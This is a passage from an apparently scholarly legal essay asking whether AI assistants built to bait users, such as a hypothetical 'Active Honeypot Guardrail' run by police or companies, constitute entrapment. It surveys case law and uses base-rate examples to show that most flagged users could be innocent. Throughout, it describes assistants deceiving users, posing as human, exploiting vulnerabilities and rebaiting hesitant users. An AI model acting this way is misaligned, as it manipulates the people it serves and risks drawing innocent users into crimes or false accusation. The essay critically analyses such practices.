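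Most federal appeals courts take a similar view, but the Second Circuit, which covers New York, treats almost any crime the government initiates as induced and relies on predisposition to separate the guilty from the entrapped. A single suggestion by an assistant could therefore get a defendant past the first stage in New York but not in Chicago.

The bait in the running example does not meet the Chicago definition because it does not ask the user to commit a crime. It falsely hints at help, and *Mayfield* lists "fraudulent representations" as a possible inducement, but the false hint would also have to make an otherwise law-abiding person likely to commit the crime. A reply that said she owed him an explanation and encouraged him to go and get one would come much closer to meeting the definition.

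Under *Mayfield*, a person is predisposed if he was ready and willing to commit the crime and likely would have done so without the government, or if he actively wanted to but had not yet found the means. The ruling calls this "chiefly probabilistic, not psychological", so the user's dark thoughts count for less than the chance that he would have acted on them. Evidence that he had recently followed her home from work would help prosecutors far more than an angry message. The most important evidence in his favour would be that the assistant overcame his reluctance.

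### Could the person have offended without help?

An earlier Seventh Circuit ruling, *United States v. Hollingsworth* (1994), held that predisposition depends on a defendant's practical position as well as his willingness. The defendants were an orthodontist and a farmer who had acquired foreign banking licences but had no customers until a customs agent approached them with money to launder. Under the ruling, a willing person is predisposed only if his experience, occupation or acquaintances make it likely that a real criminal would have drawn him into the crime if the government had not.

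Under the ruling, however, when someone has a crime "all worked out" and lacks only the means, the government can supply them without entrapping him, at least if someone else might well have done so.

Other courts have not simply adopted this approach. The legal scholar McAdams notes that a panel of the Fifth Circuit, another federal appeals court, followed *Hollingsworth*, but the full court vacated the panel's opinion because the defendant had not preserved the argument.

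*Hollingsworth* would do little to help the angry user. He needs no accomplice or special skill to wait outside a house, and a mutual friend might give him the address. The decision would be more helpful to an amateur whom an assistant drew into a fraud or a weapons plot that he had neither the knowledge nor the contacts to carry out.

### The objective test

Justice Louis Brandeis argued for a different approach in *Casey v. United States* (1928), in which jail officials had got a prisoner to offer a lawyer $20 to smuggle in morphine. Brandeis thought courts should protect their own integrity by refusing to punish a "detective-made criminal", even if he was guilty. Justice Roberts in *Sorrells* and Justice Frankfurter in *Sherman* built on this idea. Frankfurter would have judged police conduct by whether it was likely to catch only people who were already ready and willing to commit the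 crime. Roberts and Frankfurter wanted judges, not juries, to decide entrapment claims.

Section 2.13 of the Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a pattern for state criminal laws, turned the idea into a rule. An official entraps someone by encouraging an offence, in order to obtain evidence of it, in either of two ways:

- by knowingly making false statements designed to convince the person that the conduct is legal;
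- by using methods of persuasion that create a substantial risk that people who were not ready to commit the offence will commit it.

The Code does not allow the entrapment defence for an offence that includes causing or threatening bodily injury, if the victim is anyone other than the entrapper. If the user assaulted his former partner, he could not rely on entrapment under the Code, whatever the assistant had written. This exception might also cover stalking where the law defines it as involving a threat of injury.

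California adopted an objective test in *People v. Barraza* (1979), which concerned a drug sale to an undercover agent. The state's supreme court asked whether the officer's conduct was likely to induce a normally law-abiding person to commit the offence, and presumed that such a person would resist a simple opportunity. It said police go beyond offering an opportunity when they use pressure, such as badgering, or an appeal to friendship or sympathy that creates a motive other than ordinary criminal intent. They also do so when they make the crime unusually attractive, for instance by promising that it is legal or will go undetected.

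The subjective and objective tests can each protect someone whom the other does not. If an assistant spent days urging a habitual stalker to confront his victim, the objective test might excuse him, but the subjective test would not. If an unstable but previously harmless user gave in to a hint, the objective test would give him little protection, because the hint would not have moved a normally law-abiding person. He might still succeed under the subjective test in a court that defines inducement broadly.

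### England's unexceptional opportunity

In *Looseley*, Lord Nicholls suggested asking whether the police did no more than give the defendant an "unexceptional opportunity" to commit a crime. He judged this by whether they behaved as others might have been expected to behave in the circumstances. In one example from the House of Lords ruling, a taxi driver picked up plain-clothes officers, who had acted like any other passengers, in an area his licence did not cover.

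The House of Lords decided two drug cases together in *Looseley*, and the Court of Appeal's *R. v Moore & Anor* (2013) summarises both. In one, police suspected drug dealing at a pub, where an officer obtained Looseley's name as a possible supplier. The officer telephoned Looseley, who supplied drugs three times. The judges let the prosecution stand. In the other, officers sold a man cheap contraband cigarettes and asked him for heroin. He said at first that he was "not into heroin", but eventually found them some as "a favour for a favour". Lord Scott doubted that the trial judge had been entitled to stop that prosecution, but most of the judges thought he had, because the cigarettes were an inducement that did not normally go with a heroin deal.

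*Moore* shows how much the target's response matters. Undercover officers in south-east London had twice sold Mia Moore cheap cigarettes and wine before one asked whether anyone nearby had cocaine. Her lawyer called this question "the crossing of the Rubicon" because she was poor, police had not suspected her of dealing, and an officer had raised the subject. But she answered at once that she could get it, and quoted a price and a delivery time, whereas the man in the earlier case, who had also received cheap cigarettes, hesitated. The trial judge found that she had freely taken an opportunity, and the Court of Appeal also remarked on her immediate confidence.

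English judges disagree somewhat about how far a defendant's predisposition to commit the crime matters. Lord Hoffmann called it irrelevant, because the court is judging the police. Lord Nicholls said only that it was not the criterion. The legal scholar Kate Hofmeyr argues that predisposition must matter, because the courts are really asking whether the accused would have committed the crime without the undercover agent. *R v Moon* (2004) supports her. An officer pretended to be in withdrawal and badgered an addict for heroin, and the court took into account that the addict had never supplied drugs before.

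### Canada and the European Court of Human Rights

*R. v Ali Syed* (2018), a terrorism case in the English Court of Appeal, sets out the two branches of the Supreme Court of Canada's ruling in *R. v. Mack*. Under the first, police may not offer someone an opportunity to offend without reasonable suspicion or a genuine inquiry, so even a mild offer can be improper. Under the second, police who have those grounds still entrap someone if they go beyond offering an opportunity and induce the offence. The next section examines the grounds that the first branch requires.

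For the second branch, *Mack* lists factors that a judge can weigh. They include

- the type of crime and whether police had other ways to detect it;
- whether an average person in the accused's position would have given in;
- how many attempts the police made before the accused agreed;
- whether they used deceit, rewards or threats;
- whether they started the crime or joined one already under way;
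- whether they exploited friendship, compassion or a particular vulnerability, such as addiction;
- and whether their own part in the crime was out of proportion to the accused's.

The European Court of Human Rights assesses entrapment under the right to a fair trial in Article 6 of the European Convention. In *Teixeira de Castro v. Portugal* (1998), two undercover officers had asked a man for heroin. No judge had supervised the operation, the authorities had no good reason to suspect him, and he had no more heroin on him than they had asked for. The court concluded that the officers had not investigated "in an essentially passive manner" and had incited the crime.

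English judges do not take the word "passive" literally. In *Syed*, the Court of Appeal reasoned that a literal reading would rule out even a test purchase of drugs, although the European court accepts undercover work. How courts read the word matters for bait, because even a neutral question is not strictly passive.

In its later cases, the European Court of Human Rights looks closely at when the police became involved. In *Bannikova v. Russia* (2010), the applicant had agreed by telephone to sell cannabis that a supplier would bring her. The security service recorded the calls and authorised a test purchase only on the day the cannabis arrived. The court asked whether undercover agents had "joined" the crime or instigated it, and found no violation of her right to a fair trial. The court also examines how the national courts handled the claim of incitement, a step that is now necessary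 under its case law, according to a concurring opinion in *Zinin v. Russia*.

*Akbay and Others v. Germany* (2020) extended the protection to people whom the police incite indirectly. If an informer incites one person, who predictably brings in another, the second person may also have a claim. If the baited user recruited a friend to help find the user's former partner, the friend might make a similar argument.

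### The three replies under each test

The table covers cases in which the police run the assistant, the assistant gives each reply once, and the user later commits stalking. Courts have not yet settled how these tests apply to such an assistant, so the table's results are predictions.

| Test | Refusal | Neutral question about why he needs the address | Hint of help, then "What are you going to do when you find her?" |
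|---|---|---|---|
| US subjective test (*Jacobson*, *Mayfield*) | Not entrapment | Not entrapment | Probably not inducement. If the assistant also urges him on, prosecutors must prove he was ready beforehand |
| Objective test (Model Penal Code, *Barraza*) | Not entrapment | Not entrapment | Probably acceptable. Appeals to sympathy or false assurances that his plan is legal could change the result |
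| England (*Looseley*) | Not entrapment | Not entrapment | Uncertain, because it depends on whose behaviour the court treats as ordinary |
| Canada (*Mack*) | Not entrapment | Probably not entrapment, since it offers no opportunity | Possible entrapment if the hint counts as an offered opportunity and police lacked grounds for it |
| European Court of Human Rights | Not incitement | Probably not incitement | Probably not incitement if he was already planning the offence, but less clear if he was not |

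A single bait reply therefore passes most of the tests, but baiting systems seldom stop at one. The Active Honeypot Guardrail can bait a user again when his answer is unclear. A user who writes "I don't know, maybe I should leave it" has been unclear, but he has also shown the reluctance that American courts look for. If the system responds to his hesitation by baiting him again, it starts to resemble the informant who kept returning to Mayfield.

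### Persistence, tailoring and authority

Unlike a human investigator, an assistant doesn't get tired or have other cases to work on. It can reply at any hour and bring up the former partner every time the user opens the chat. Courts often count how many attempts an investigator made, but a raw count is a poor measure for a chat because the assistant normally answers every message, and could send fifty replies in an hour without pressuring the user. It would make more sense to count how often the assistant returned to the subject after the user had dropped it or expressed doubt.

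An assistant can also tailor its replies to the user, as the inspector did by hand when he wrote as Carl Long. It may have a record of what the user said about his loneliness, his drinking and the arguments that make him angry. If training had rewarded replies that kept people talking, a bait model could use this material to exploit a weakness without being instructed to.

The objective test handles tailoring badly if courts consider only how a normally law-abiding person would respond, because a sentence that leaves most readers unmoved may be the one that persuades its target. *Mack* handles it better because courts consider an average person in the accused's position and look separately at vulnerability. The subjective test can also account for tailoring, since *Sherman* condemned playing on an innocent person's weaknesses, but only for a defendant who was not already predisposed.

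People also ask assistants for advice, which gives an assistant's replies a kind of authority that a drug buyer's words lack. Suppose an assistant tells a user that anyone is entitled to find out where a former partner lives. If the detectives who designed the reply knew this was false, it could be entrapment under the Model Penal Code's rule on false statements about legality. The "Far Eastern Trading Company" similarly cited legal advice to reassure Jacobson. Silence is harder to assess, because a user who expects an assistant to refuse improper requests may take the lack of any objection as a sign that his plan is acceptable.

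This makes Lord Nicholls's yardstick difficult to apply. An undercover drug buyer can be compared with an ordinary drug buyer, but an undercover assistant has no such obvious counterpart. If it is compared with a friend who shares the user's anger, a hint about tracing people looks unexceptional. The hint looks less so if the comparison is with an ordinary assistant, which would probably refuse or ask why the user wanted the address. The second comparison seems fairer, because the user thought he was talking to an ordinary assistant and relied on it as one.

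### The user who raised the subject

A prosecutor's best answer is that nobody approached the angry user. He started the conversation, named the woman and asked where she lived, and he could have closed the chat at any time. Jacobson, by contrast, received unsolicited letters for more than two years, and a co-worker kept approaching Mayfield. The user's first message is also evidence from before the bait, which the prosecution largely lacked in *Jacobson*.

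A federal appeals ruling from November 2025, the First Circuit's *United States v. Medina-Ortiz*, supports this argument. It concerned an online sting that resembles baiting more closely than most. An FBI agent placed a personal ad and told Nelson Medina-Ortiz, who answered it, that "she" was 14. He replied that he did not go out with minors, but wrote again a couple of hours later. He later sent a sexually suggestive photograph. When he proposed films, meals and the beach, the agent answered "fun! and what else?" and kept asking for his ideas.

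Medina-Ortiz argued that this coaxing was inducement. The First Circuit disagreed, because he had resumed contact after learning the supposed girl's age and had sent the photograph before the agent asked what else they might do. Inducement required something like excessive pressure, a threat or exploiting an unfair advantage. The ruling suggests that open questions may be safe when the user has already turned the conversation toward a crime, even if they are meant to get him to incriminate himself.

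*Syed* supports the same conclusion. Haroon Syed, a young man whose teachers had worried that others were grooming him, went online and contacted a Security Service officer posing as an extremist. In their first exchange Syed asked about getting "the gear", and he went on to ask for a machine gun and a bomb. The officer told him that guns would be expensive and hard to find, but Syed kept pressing for nearly six months. The trial judge found that Syed had been "in the driving seat" and that nobody had lured him, even if he was vulnerable. The Court of Appeal rejected his argument that European law now required a fundamentally different approach from *Looseley*.

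But Medina-Ortiz and Syed had both done more than ask for something that has innocent uses. Syed asked for weapons. The angry user asked for an address, which someone with court papers to serve might also do, and that request doesn't by itself raise the subject of stalking. It falls within the kind of broad range of conduct, not all of it criminal, that the U.S. Supreme Court thought proved little about Jacobson.

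The First Circuit drew a similar line when it distinguished *United States v. Gamache* (1998), in which a detective posed as a mother. The defendant was at first interested in the mother, and the detective was the first to bring up sex with her children and then escalated the subject. In *United States v. Anderson* (7th Cir. 2022), the defendant traded hundreds of messages with an FBI agent who first claimed to be an 18-year-old woman and later a 15-year-old girl. The appeals court held that the trial judge should have let the jury consider the entrapment defence, because this requires only "some evidence" that the defendant was induced and was not predisposed to commit the crime.

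For the angry user, much would therefore depend on who first mentioned going to the woman's home. If he mentioned it in his opening message, the prosecution would have a strong reply to an entrapment claim. If he mentioned it after the assistant asked an open question, the prosecution could still rely on *Medina-Ortiz*, though less than if he had already shown a criminal purpose. If the assistant asked whether he planned to wait outside her door before he had written anything of the kind, the case would look more like *Gamache*.

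## Who may be baited: suspicion, error rates and permission

The inducement tests limit how hard an investigator may push someone. Canada's *Mack* ruling also limits whom the police may approach. They must have reasonable suspicion, which means they can state facts that give them grounds to think a person or place is connected with crime.

American federal law generally does not require suspicion before an undercover investigation. When Keith Jacobson first appealed, a panel of the Eighth Circuit threw out his conviction because the postal inspectors had lacked reasonable suspicion when they began writing to him. The full court reinstated it in 1990, holding that the Constitution does not require such suspicion. The U.S. Supreme Court later reversed on the question of predisposition instead. Federal agents may therefore test almost anyone, and the courts look at predisposition afterwards.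 English law takes a middle position. In *Looseley*, Lord Nicholls treated suspicion as a sign of good faith but accepted that random testing may be the only practical way to police some trades.

In *Ahmad*, the Supreme Court of Canada gave several reasons for requiring police to have suspicion before they make an offer. Judges can check this requirement, because police must disclose the facts they had at the time. A rule against bad faith alone would make judges rely on the officers' own account. The suspicion requirement also protects everyone, whereas a test based on predisposition gives people with criminal records less protection. The majority also worried about whom officers would choose to test if they could act on hunches, since entrapment is a "breeding ground for racial profiling".

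### Two phone calls in Ahmad

The ruling covered two drug cases that began with tips of unknown reliability. In one, an officer had heard that someone called "Romeo" was selling drugs from a certain phone number. He rang the number without checking the tip, said "Matt" had told him to call, and asked whether the man could help him out. The man, Javid Ahmad, replied, "What do you need?" The officer asked for "2 soft", slang for two grams of powder cocaine, only after that reply.

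In the other case, police had a file that identified a cocaine dealer called "Jay" as Landon Williams, but could not show how they had made the connection. An officer phoned, confirmed that he was speaking to Jay, invented a mutual acquaintance and said "I need 80", meaning $80 worth of crack cocaine. Williams agreed to meet him.

All nine judges upheld Ahmad's conviction. Five of the nine found that police had entrapped Williams and restored a stay of proceedings, a court order that halts a prosecution because continuing it would be unfair or an abuse. The majority held that a bare tip is not reasonable suspicion. Police can find support for the tip during the call, but they must do so before they offer the opportunity to commit a crime. Ahmad had shown no surprise when a stranger asked him for unspecified help, which suggested that he was used to such calls, though the majority considered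 his case extremely close. Williams had confirmed only a first name before the officer asked for drugs.

The dissenting judges thought a reasonable observer would be "utterly bewildered" by the different results, since both officers had done what the public would expect after such a tip. They would have required only a genuine purpose, a factual basis beyond a hunch and a tightly limited location. The majority answered that if a name and number were enough, the rule would not restrict police, because they need a number to call anyone. The same concern applies more strongly to an assistant, which can bait any of its users without looking up a number.

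The two calls suggest how a police-run assistant should treat the angry user. A flag on his request from a classifier, a program that sorts messages by apparent risk, is something like a bare tip. Baiting him at once would resemble what the officer who asked for "80" did. The assistant could instead ask why he needs the address and bait him only if his answer pointed to a crime.

Bait may not count as an opportunity in the Canadian sense, which weakens the comparison. According to the Supreme Court of Canada, police talking to a suspect offer an opportunity when the suspect could complete the offence by answering "yes". Offering to sell cocaine is itself trafficking in Canada, so Williams committed the crime on the phone. Telling an assistant about a plan to confront a former partner is usually not a crime, so police might be free to ask about it without any suspicion. They would have less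 freedom if words alone could complete the crime, as when someone agrees to pay for an attack.

### Project Raphael

Police do not always have to suspect a particular person. They may also offer an opportunity to anyone in a place where they reasonably suspect crime, if they define the place precisely and genuinely aim to investigate. In *R. v. Barnes* (1991), the place was a six-block area of Vancouver where drug dealing was common. The majority in *Ahmad* accepted that a phone number could be a place, but thought that an entire website or social media platform would rarely, if ever, be precise enough. It suggested that judges consider

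- how serious the crime is;
- the time of day, and how many people and activities the operation might affect;
- whether profiling, stereotypes or people's vulnerabilities influenced the choice of place;
- how much privacy people expect there;
- how important the place is to free expression;
- and whether police had less intrusive methods.

The Supreme Court of Canada applied these factors to a website in *R. v. Ramelson* (2022). Police in York Region, just north of Toronto, had evidence that minors were selling sex through the escort pages of Backpage, a classified-ads site. A two-week investigation in 2013 had found nine. From 2014 to 2017 the police ran Project Raphael, posting their own ads that gave the age as 18, the site's minimum, but used words such as "young" and "new". An officer posing as the escort agreed to a sale by text message, then said the escort was under age. If the man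 continued, the officer invited him to a hotel room, where police arrested him. They arrested 104 men in 20 days of operation.

Corey Ramelson answered one of the ads in March 2017. Its photographs showed an officer in her thirties wearing a T-shirt from a local high school. After 27 minutes of messages, when he had already agreed to a transaction, the officer told him that she and her friend were under 18. She then said they were 14, and he went to the hotel.

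The trial judge at first rejected Ramelson's entrapment claim. He changed his mind after *Ahmad*, because he found that Backpage was too broad a space and that most of its escort traffic involved adults. An appeal court and all nine judges of the Supreme Court disagreed. The Supreme Court defined the space as the ads on York Region's escort pages that emphasised extreme youth. Users met the police only if they opened such an ad and texted the number. The crime was also serious, and investigating the sellers had done little to reduce it.

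The number of people the project reached still troubled the court. The inspector who designed it knew that some of the men who replied would want only adults. Police found the volume of replies "overwhelming" but never counted them, and most of the men appear to have stopped responding once they learned the supposed age. Justice Andromache Karakatsanis, who wrote the judgment, thought this suggested the project had affected many people who would not have offended on their own.

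An operation can harm these people even if police never charge them. Some disclosed intimate details they expected to keep from the state, and others may stop using an online space if they think police are watching it. A larger operation also has more chances to create a crime. Officers on a street can approach people only one at a time, which limits all these harms, but an online ad has no such limit. But the judges did not set a maximum number of people, and they faulted the trial judge for giving numbers too much weight.

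Karakatsanis added that missing records can be unfair to defendants, who have to prove entrapment and may need to know how many people the police contacted. Police who baited people through an assistant would have little excuse for not counting them, because the software could log every bait it sent.

### Could a chat service be narrow enough?

A general chat service with many millions of users is almost certainly too broad a space to support reasonable suspicion. People use it for homework, contracts, medical worries and company, and Karakatsanis wrote that online spaces with many functions will usually be too broad. She also observed that people may explore ideas online that they would not express in public, which strengthens the case for privacy. In a court filing about a website, the BCCLA (2021) warned that loosely defined online spaces would let police test the virtue of hundreds or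 thousands of innocent people. The number could be far higher on a large chat service.

Police would probably try to define a smaller space, such as all conversations in which a user asks where a former partner lives. *Ramelson* offers some support for this, since one type of ad within a website was precise enough. But police there had years of experience linking that type of ad to a particular crime. Here they would need comparable evidence that requests for a former partner's address often lead to stalking, although people serving court papers or collecting debts make the same request. They also could not define the space as everyone a classifier flags, because their suspicion would then be only as reliable as the classifier.

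A service built for crime would be different. Karakatsanis accepted that crime can be so common in an online space that police may suspect the whole space, and cited a case about fentanyl sales on the dark web. A chatbot that its makers advertise to fraudsters might be such a space.

Even in a narrow enough space, police may offer only a crime that is rationally connected to the one they suspect and proportionate to it. If they suspected that the angry user wanted to pester his former partner, they could not have the assistant offer him a gun.

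### Why most baited users could be innocent

How much suspicion a flag justifies depends on the classifier's errors and on how rare malicious users are. *Policing Entrapment* borrows an example from McAdams in which one person in 1,000 would offend without encouragement. A sting catches that person but also draws in 5% of the others, about 50 people who would not otherwise have offended. If a quarter of the 1,000 were ready to offend, the same sting would catch those 250 and about 38 others, which is much easier to defend.

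This example, with invented figures, applies the same reasoning to an assistant. A service has 1,000,000 users, of whom 100 are malicious. Its classifier flags 95% of the malicious users (95 people) and wrongly flags 1% of the rest (9,999 people). The assistant baits all 10,094 flagged users, fewer than 1% of whom are malicious.

Suppose 90% of the malicious users who receive bait follow it, and only 2% of the innocent ones do. About 86 malicious users and 200 innocent ones follow the bait. About 70% of those who follow it are therefore innocent, though the provider may regard them all as confirmed wrongdoers.

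The calculation is shorter in odds:

odds that a "confirmed" user is malicious = starting odds × (95% / 1%) × (90% / 2%)

The starting odds that a user is malicious are 100 to 999,900, or 1 to 9,999. The classifier multiplies these odds by 95 and the bait multiplies them by 45, a combined increase of more than four thousandfold. The resulting odds are about 0.43 to 1, or a 30% chance that the user is malicious, so the user is still probably innocent.

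Multiplying the two ratios assumes that the classifier and the bait make independent errors. Innocent users whom the classifier flags must be no more likely to follow the bait than other innocent users, and the same must hold among malicious users. This is doubtful, because the classifier may flag a process server whose request resembles a stalker's, and if he answers the bait by saying he will wait outside the woman's home, his answer will resemble a stalker's too. If 10% of the wrongly flagged users followed the bait, instead of 2%, about 92% of the "confirmed" users would be innocent.

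The next table changes one figure at a time.

| Change to the example | People baited | Innocent share of those "confirmed" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10,094 | 70% |
| The classifier flags every malicious user | 10,099 | 69% |
| Every baited malicious user follows the bait | 10,094 | 68% |
| The classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent users, not 1% | 1,095 | 19% |
| 0.2% of baited innocent users follow the bait, not 2% | 10,094 | 19% |
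| 1,000 users are malicious, not 100 | 10,940 | 19% |

Catching more malicious users hardly helps, because the example already assumes the system catches most of them. The rarity of malicious users matters most, but a provider can do little about it except confine bait to a group in which crime is more common. The Canadian rule on narrow spaces pushes police to do the same. Of the figures a provider can improve directly, the classifier's false-alarm rate matters most, because lowering it also greatly reduces the number of people baited. The published test of the Active Honeypot Guardrail did not measure that rate.

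Reasonable suspicion requires only a reasonable possibility of crime, and Canadian courts do not express it as a percentage. But the majority in *Ahmad* held that characteristics shared by many innocent people are not signs of crime. A flag that is wrong about 99 times in 100 would be hard to defend as the only reason for baiting someone.

### Who approves undercover work

Undercover work by people usually needs approval from someone other than the officer who does it. The 2002 Attorney General's Guidelines on FBI Undercover Operations let the head of a field office approve routine operations for up to six months. Sensitive operations, such as those involving political organisations, religious groups or the news media, need committee review and then approval from headquarters.

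The guidelines also restrict what agents may offer. It must be reasonably clear to potential targets that the proposed activity is illegal, the offer must be justifiable for that type of crime, and the approving official must reasonably expect it to reveal illegal activity. Normally there must also be some indication that the target has committed or is likely to commit similar crimes, or agents must design the opportunity so that the people it attracts are probably predisposed. This is close to the Canadian rule, but it is internal policy that a defendant cannot enforce in court.

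The guidelines were written for human agents. They generally treat more than three substantive contacts with the people under investigation as an undercover operation, and several online messages can count as one contact. An assistant could bait thousands of people once each, and it is unclear how an official would weigh so many brief contacts.

In the United Kingdom, the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 covers informers and undercover officers, whom it calls covert human intelligence sources. A source is a person who forms or maintains a relationship with someone for the hidden purpose of obtaining information. An authorising officer must believe that using the source is proportionate and necessary for a purpose listed in the Act, such as preventing or detecting crime. One officer must deal with the source day to day and another must oversee the arrangement. For undercover police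 officers, rules made in 2013 require authorisation from an assistant chief constable or someone of similar rank. Operations longer than a year also need approval from an independent commissioner, who is now a serving or former senior judge.

A bot is almost certainly not a source, because a source under the Act must be a "person", which includes organisations but not software. The officer who runs the bot could be one, however. If he uses it to win the angry user's confidence and learn his plans, he is arguably forming the relationship himself, as he would be if he typed the messages under a false name. Otherwise police could avoid the rules by automating the conversation. Even if a court decided that the officer was not a source, the police might still need separate authorisation for directed surveillance, which is planned covert monitoring likely to reveal private information.

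Authorising the officer would not solve the problem of scale. A handler can get to know an informer and ask about each meeting, but nobody could follow 10,094 conversations that way. An official could approve the bot's instructions in advance and have people review a sample of its messages, but the Act expects closer supervision of a human source.

### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

These approval rules apply to public authorities. The European Union's AI Act also covers private companies. Article 50 requires providers to make sure that people who interact directly with an AI system know it is AI, unless this is obvious. The law firm Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that this duty has applied to systems in every risk category since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act, deferred only certain obligations in Article 50, according to Morgan Lewis' *EU AI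 Act’s Transparency Rules* (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, with lower limits for small and medium-sized companies, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard.

The duty to disclose does not cover AI systems that the law authorises to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crimes, subject to appropriate safeguards for other people's rights. Systems that the public can use to report a crime must still disclose that they are AI. A police force in the EU could therefore let a persona like Overwatch's pass as human if the law authorised it. A company that ran such personas for itself would probably break the rule, because its own wish to catch wrongdoers is not legal authorisation. The European Commission's guidelines on Article 50, published on 20 July 2026, are not binding, but Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* notes that the Commission means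 them to shape enforcement by national authorities.

Article 50 does much less for someone who knowingly uses an AI assistant. The angry user already knows that he is talking to software, but the duty to disclose that a system is AI does not require the provider to tell him that the software's reply is meant to collect evidence against him.

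## When the one who baits is a private company

Suppose a company baits the angry user without any contact with the police, and prosecutors later charge him with stalking. In the United States he would generally have no entrapment defence, because inducement by a private person does not count. The Second Circuit's *U.S. v. Valencia* (1980) restates this rule from earlier cases. In one of them the court approved a jury instruction that entrapment "must come from the government", through an official or someone acting under an official's orders and direction.

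The entrapment defence does not apply when a private person did the baiting, however badly that person behaved. *The Government Beguiled Me* (Gideon Yaffe, 2005), a philosophical article about this rule, quotes a federal appeals court that refused to allow the defence however "outrageous" the private conduct. A defendant can still plead duress if a private person forced him into a crime, but bait rarely involves threats. The same message could therefore lead to an acquittal if detectives wrote it, but provide no defence if a company did.

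### The same temptation from a different source

Yaffe imagines two people who have never stolen anything or thought of doing so. A private criminal offers one of them the security codes to a building that holds something worth stealing, and a government agent who hopes to prosecute makes the other the same offer. Both give in, and police arrest them as they leave with the goods. Both thieves believed they were dealing with a private person, so they had the same thoughts and made the same choice, but only the one tempted by the agent has an entrapment defence.

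The main objection to the rule is that the person who gives in is in the same position whoever does the tempting. In 1864 a New York court used this point to reject entrapment defences altogether. The judges reasoned that God had not excused Eve when she said that the serpent beguiled her, and they saw no reason to be more lenient when the government did the tempting.

The objection is awkward for the subjective test. If a person who was not predisposed is innocent when a detective tempts him, he should be equally innocent when a company does. Yaffe argues that the objective test has the same problem, even though it concerns government misconduct and a private tempter involves none. Its defenders must still explain why it is wrong for police to ensnare someone who was not ready to offend. If they say that such a person is not really culpable, the same is true of a private tempter's victim.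 If they say that the police pressed too hard, a private person can press just as hard.

They could also say that the state contradicts itself when it punishes a crime it encouraged. Yaffe replies that tempting someone to commit a crime is not the same as telling him it is legal. I find this reply less convincing than the others. A court can refuse to help officials benefit from a crime they caused, as Justice Frankfurter proposed in *Sherman*, even if the officials never said it was legal and the defendant is fully culpable.

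Yaffe's own solution depends on what the tempter is trying to achieve. He holds that people deserve punishment only if, at some point, the law required them to count an act's illegality as a reason against it and they chose the act anyway. But a feature that all the options share gives no reason to prefer one over another. If every option costs $100, the person choosing can ignore the $100.

Yaffe argues that government agents specifically seek illegal conduct. When their target refuses one criminal offer, they come back with a more attractive one. The more determined they are, the more of his options end in a crime, and the less reason the illegality of any one option gives him to reject it. Private tempters usually want something else, such as money. If a change in the law made half the items in a pornography catalogue legal, undercover agents would remove those items, while a commercial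 seller would keep selling everything.

Yaffe admits that he cannot show this difference is large enough to decide who deserves punishment. His argument also fully applies only to a tempter with unlimited power and determination, whereas real investigators eventually give up. An assistant that can keep baiting a user indefinitely comes closer to that tempter than a detective does, although the user can still close the chat.

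Yaffe also accepts that some private parties aim at illegality. In his example, a child-advocacy group loses patience with the FBI and tempts people to buy child pornography so that prosecutors can charge them. He thinks the group's targets are not culpable either, if the group is zealous enough. On this view, the government's involvement matters mainly as evidence of what the tempter was trying to do.

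A provider that baits users to collect evidence against them is more like this group than like a drug dealer. But the provider may be seeking an admission rather than a crime. If the Active Honeypot Guardrail cuts the angry user off as soon as he writes that he will wait outside her door, the provider has not tried to get him to go there. Yaffe's reasoning would help the user only if the provider kept adjusting its bait until he broke the law.

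Some scholars would abandon the distinction between public and private tempters. Allen et al. (1999), in *Clarifying Entrapment*, describe the distinction as a continuing controversy, and Yaffe reports that they would allow the defence whenever anyone offered more than the market rate for a crime. Yaffe rejects this proposal because people tempted by private parties should not have a defence, but that assumes the rule in dispute.

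### Civilian decoys in England

English courts do not treat entrapment as a defence, but they can stay a prosecution because of it. In *R v TL* (2018), the Court of Appeal had to decide whether a private citizen's sting could justify a stay.

In spring 2017 someone used the phone of a man known as L to look in a chatroom for a woman aged 18 to 29 to have sex with L and his girlfriend. Mr U, who ran a group called Predator Hunters, joined the chatroom as "Bexie". He had to register her as 18, but he gave her age as 14 in her profile and again in his first reply. The person using L's phone said that was fine, proposed a meeting and later sent a photograph of newly bought condoms. Mr U tipped off the police, who arrested L at his flat at the agreed time. L's defence was that his girlfriend had sent the messages, which she denied.

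The trial judge found that Mr U had no reasonable suspicion that people were using the chatroom to groom children. He applied the same rules to Mr U as he would have to a police officer, and stayed the case. The Court of Appeal overturned the stay and ordered a new trial. It reasoned that *Looseley* was about the misuse of state power, which was absent here. A private person's misconduct could still justify a stay, but only if it was so gross that relying on the resulting evidence would compromise the court's integrity. The judges expected this to be rare and knew of no reported case in which a higher court had found misconduct that serious.

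Mr U's conduct was nowhere near that threshold. He had committed no offence and had let the other person take the lead. The judges thought even police officers could have done much the same, partly because other hunters had pointed him to the chatroom. But they did not endorse his methods, and they repeated police concerns that private stings can disrupt investigations, put people in danger and produce evidence that courts cannot use.

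Because Mr U would have passed the test for police officers, the judges did not have to say how much worse a private person's conduct must be to justify a stay. In *Non-State Entrapment*, a critique of the ruling, the Cambridge law lecturer Stark calls the standard vague. He notes that a trial judge had earlier stayed a prosecution of the singer Tulisa Contostavlos after a journalist's sting. But the journalist apparently lacked credibility and had allegedly tried to interfere with the case, and nobody appealed, so the decision offers little guidance.

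### Hofmeyr and Stark on private stings

Kate Hofmeyr would not allow stays for private entrapment. Stark groups her with writers who think private entrapment cannot threaten a court's integrity. On this view, state entrapment is wrong because it is hypocritical for the state's courts to condemn a crime that the state's own agents encouraged. There is no such hypocrisy when a company or a vigilante encourages the crime. Hofmeyr would instead have judges exclude unfairly obtained evidence, and accepts that a prosecution may collapse if too little evidence remains.

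Stark thinks hypocrisy is only part of the problem. He argues that a court also needs good grounds to infer that the defendant was already offending, or looking for a chance to offend, before the tempter appeared. Without those grounds, the sting may have produced a crime that would not otherwise have happened. He compares evidence from entrapment to evidence obtained by torture, which English courts reject whoever did the torturing, though he accepts that entrapment is much less serious.

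Private stings usually lack the training, supervision and recording that help a court make this inference safely. Stark therefore concludes that stays should be more likely in private cases than in comparable police cases, the opposite of what *TL* appears to say. If private citizens had badgered the addict in *R v Moon* as the police did, a court following *TL* would have to ask whether their conduct was gross. Stark would see even more reason for a stay.

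Stark's argument seems better when the concern is that innocent people may be drawn into crime. Its implications for a provider are mixed. A complete chat log is a better record than many undercover officers produce, but it only helps a court see what happened, and it may show that the assistant kept baiting a user who was having second thoughts.

### Sutherland and the privacy of the chat

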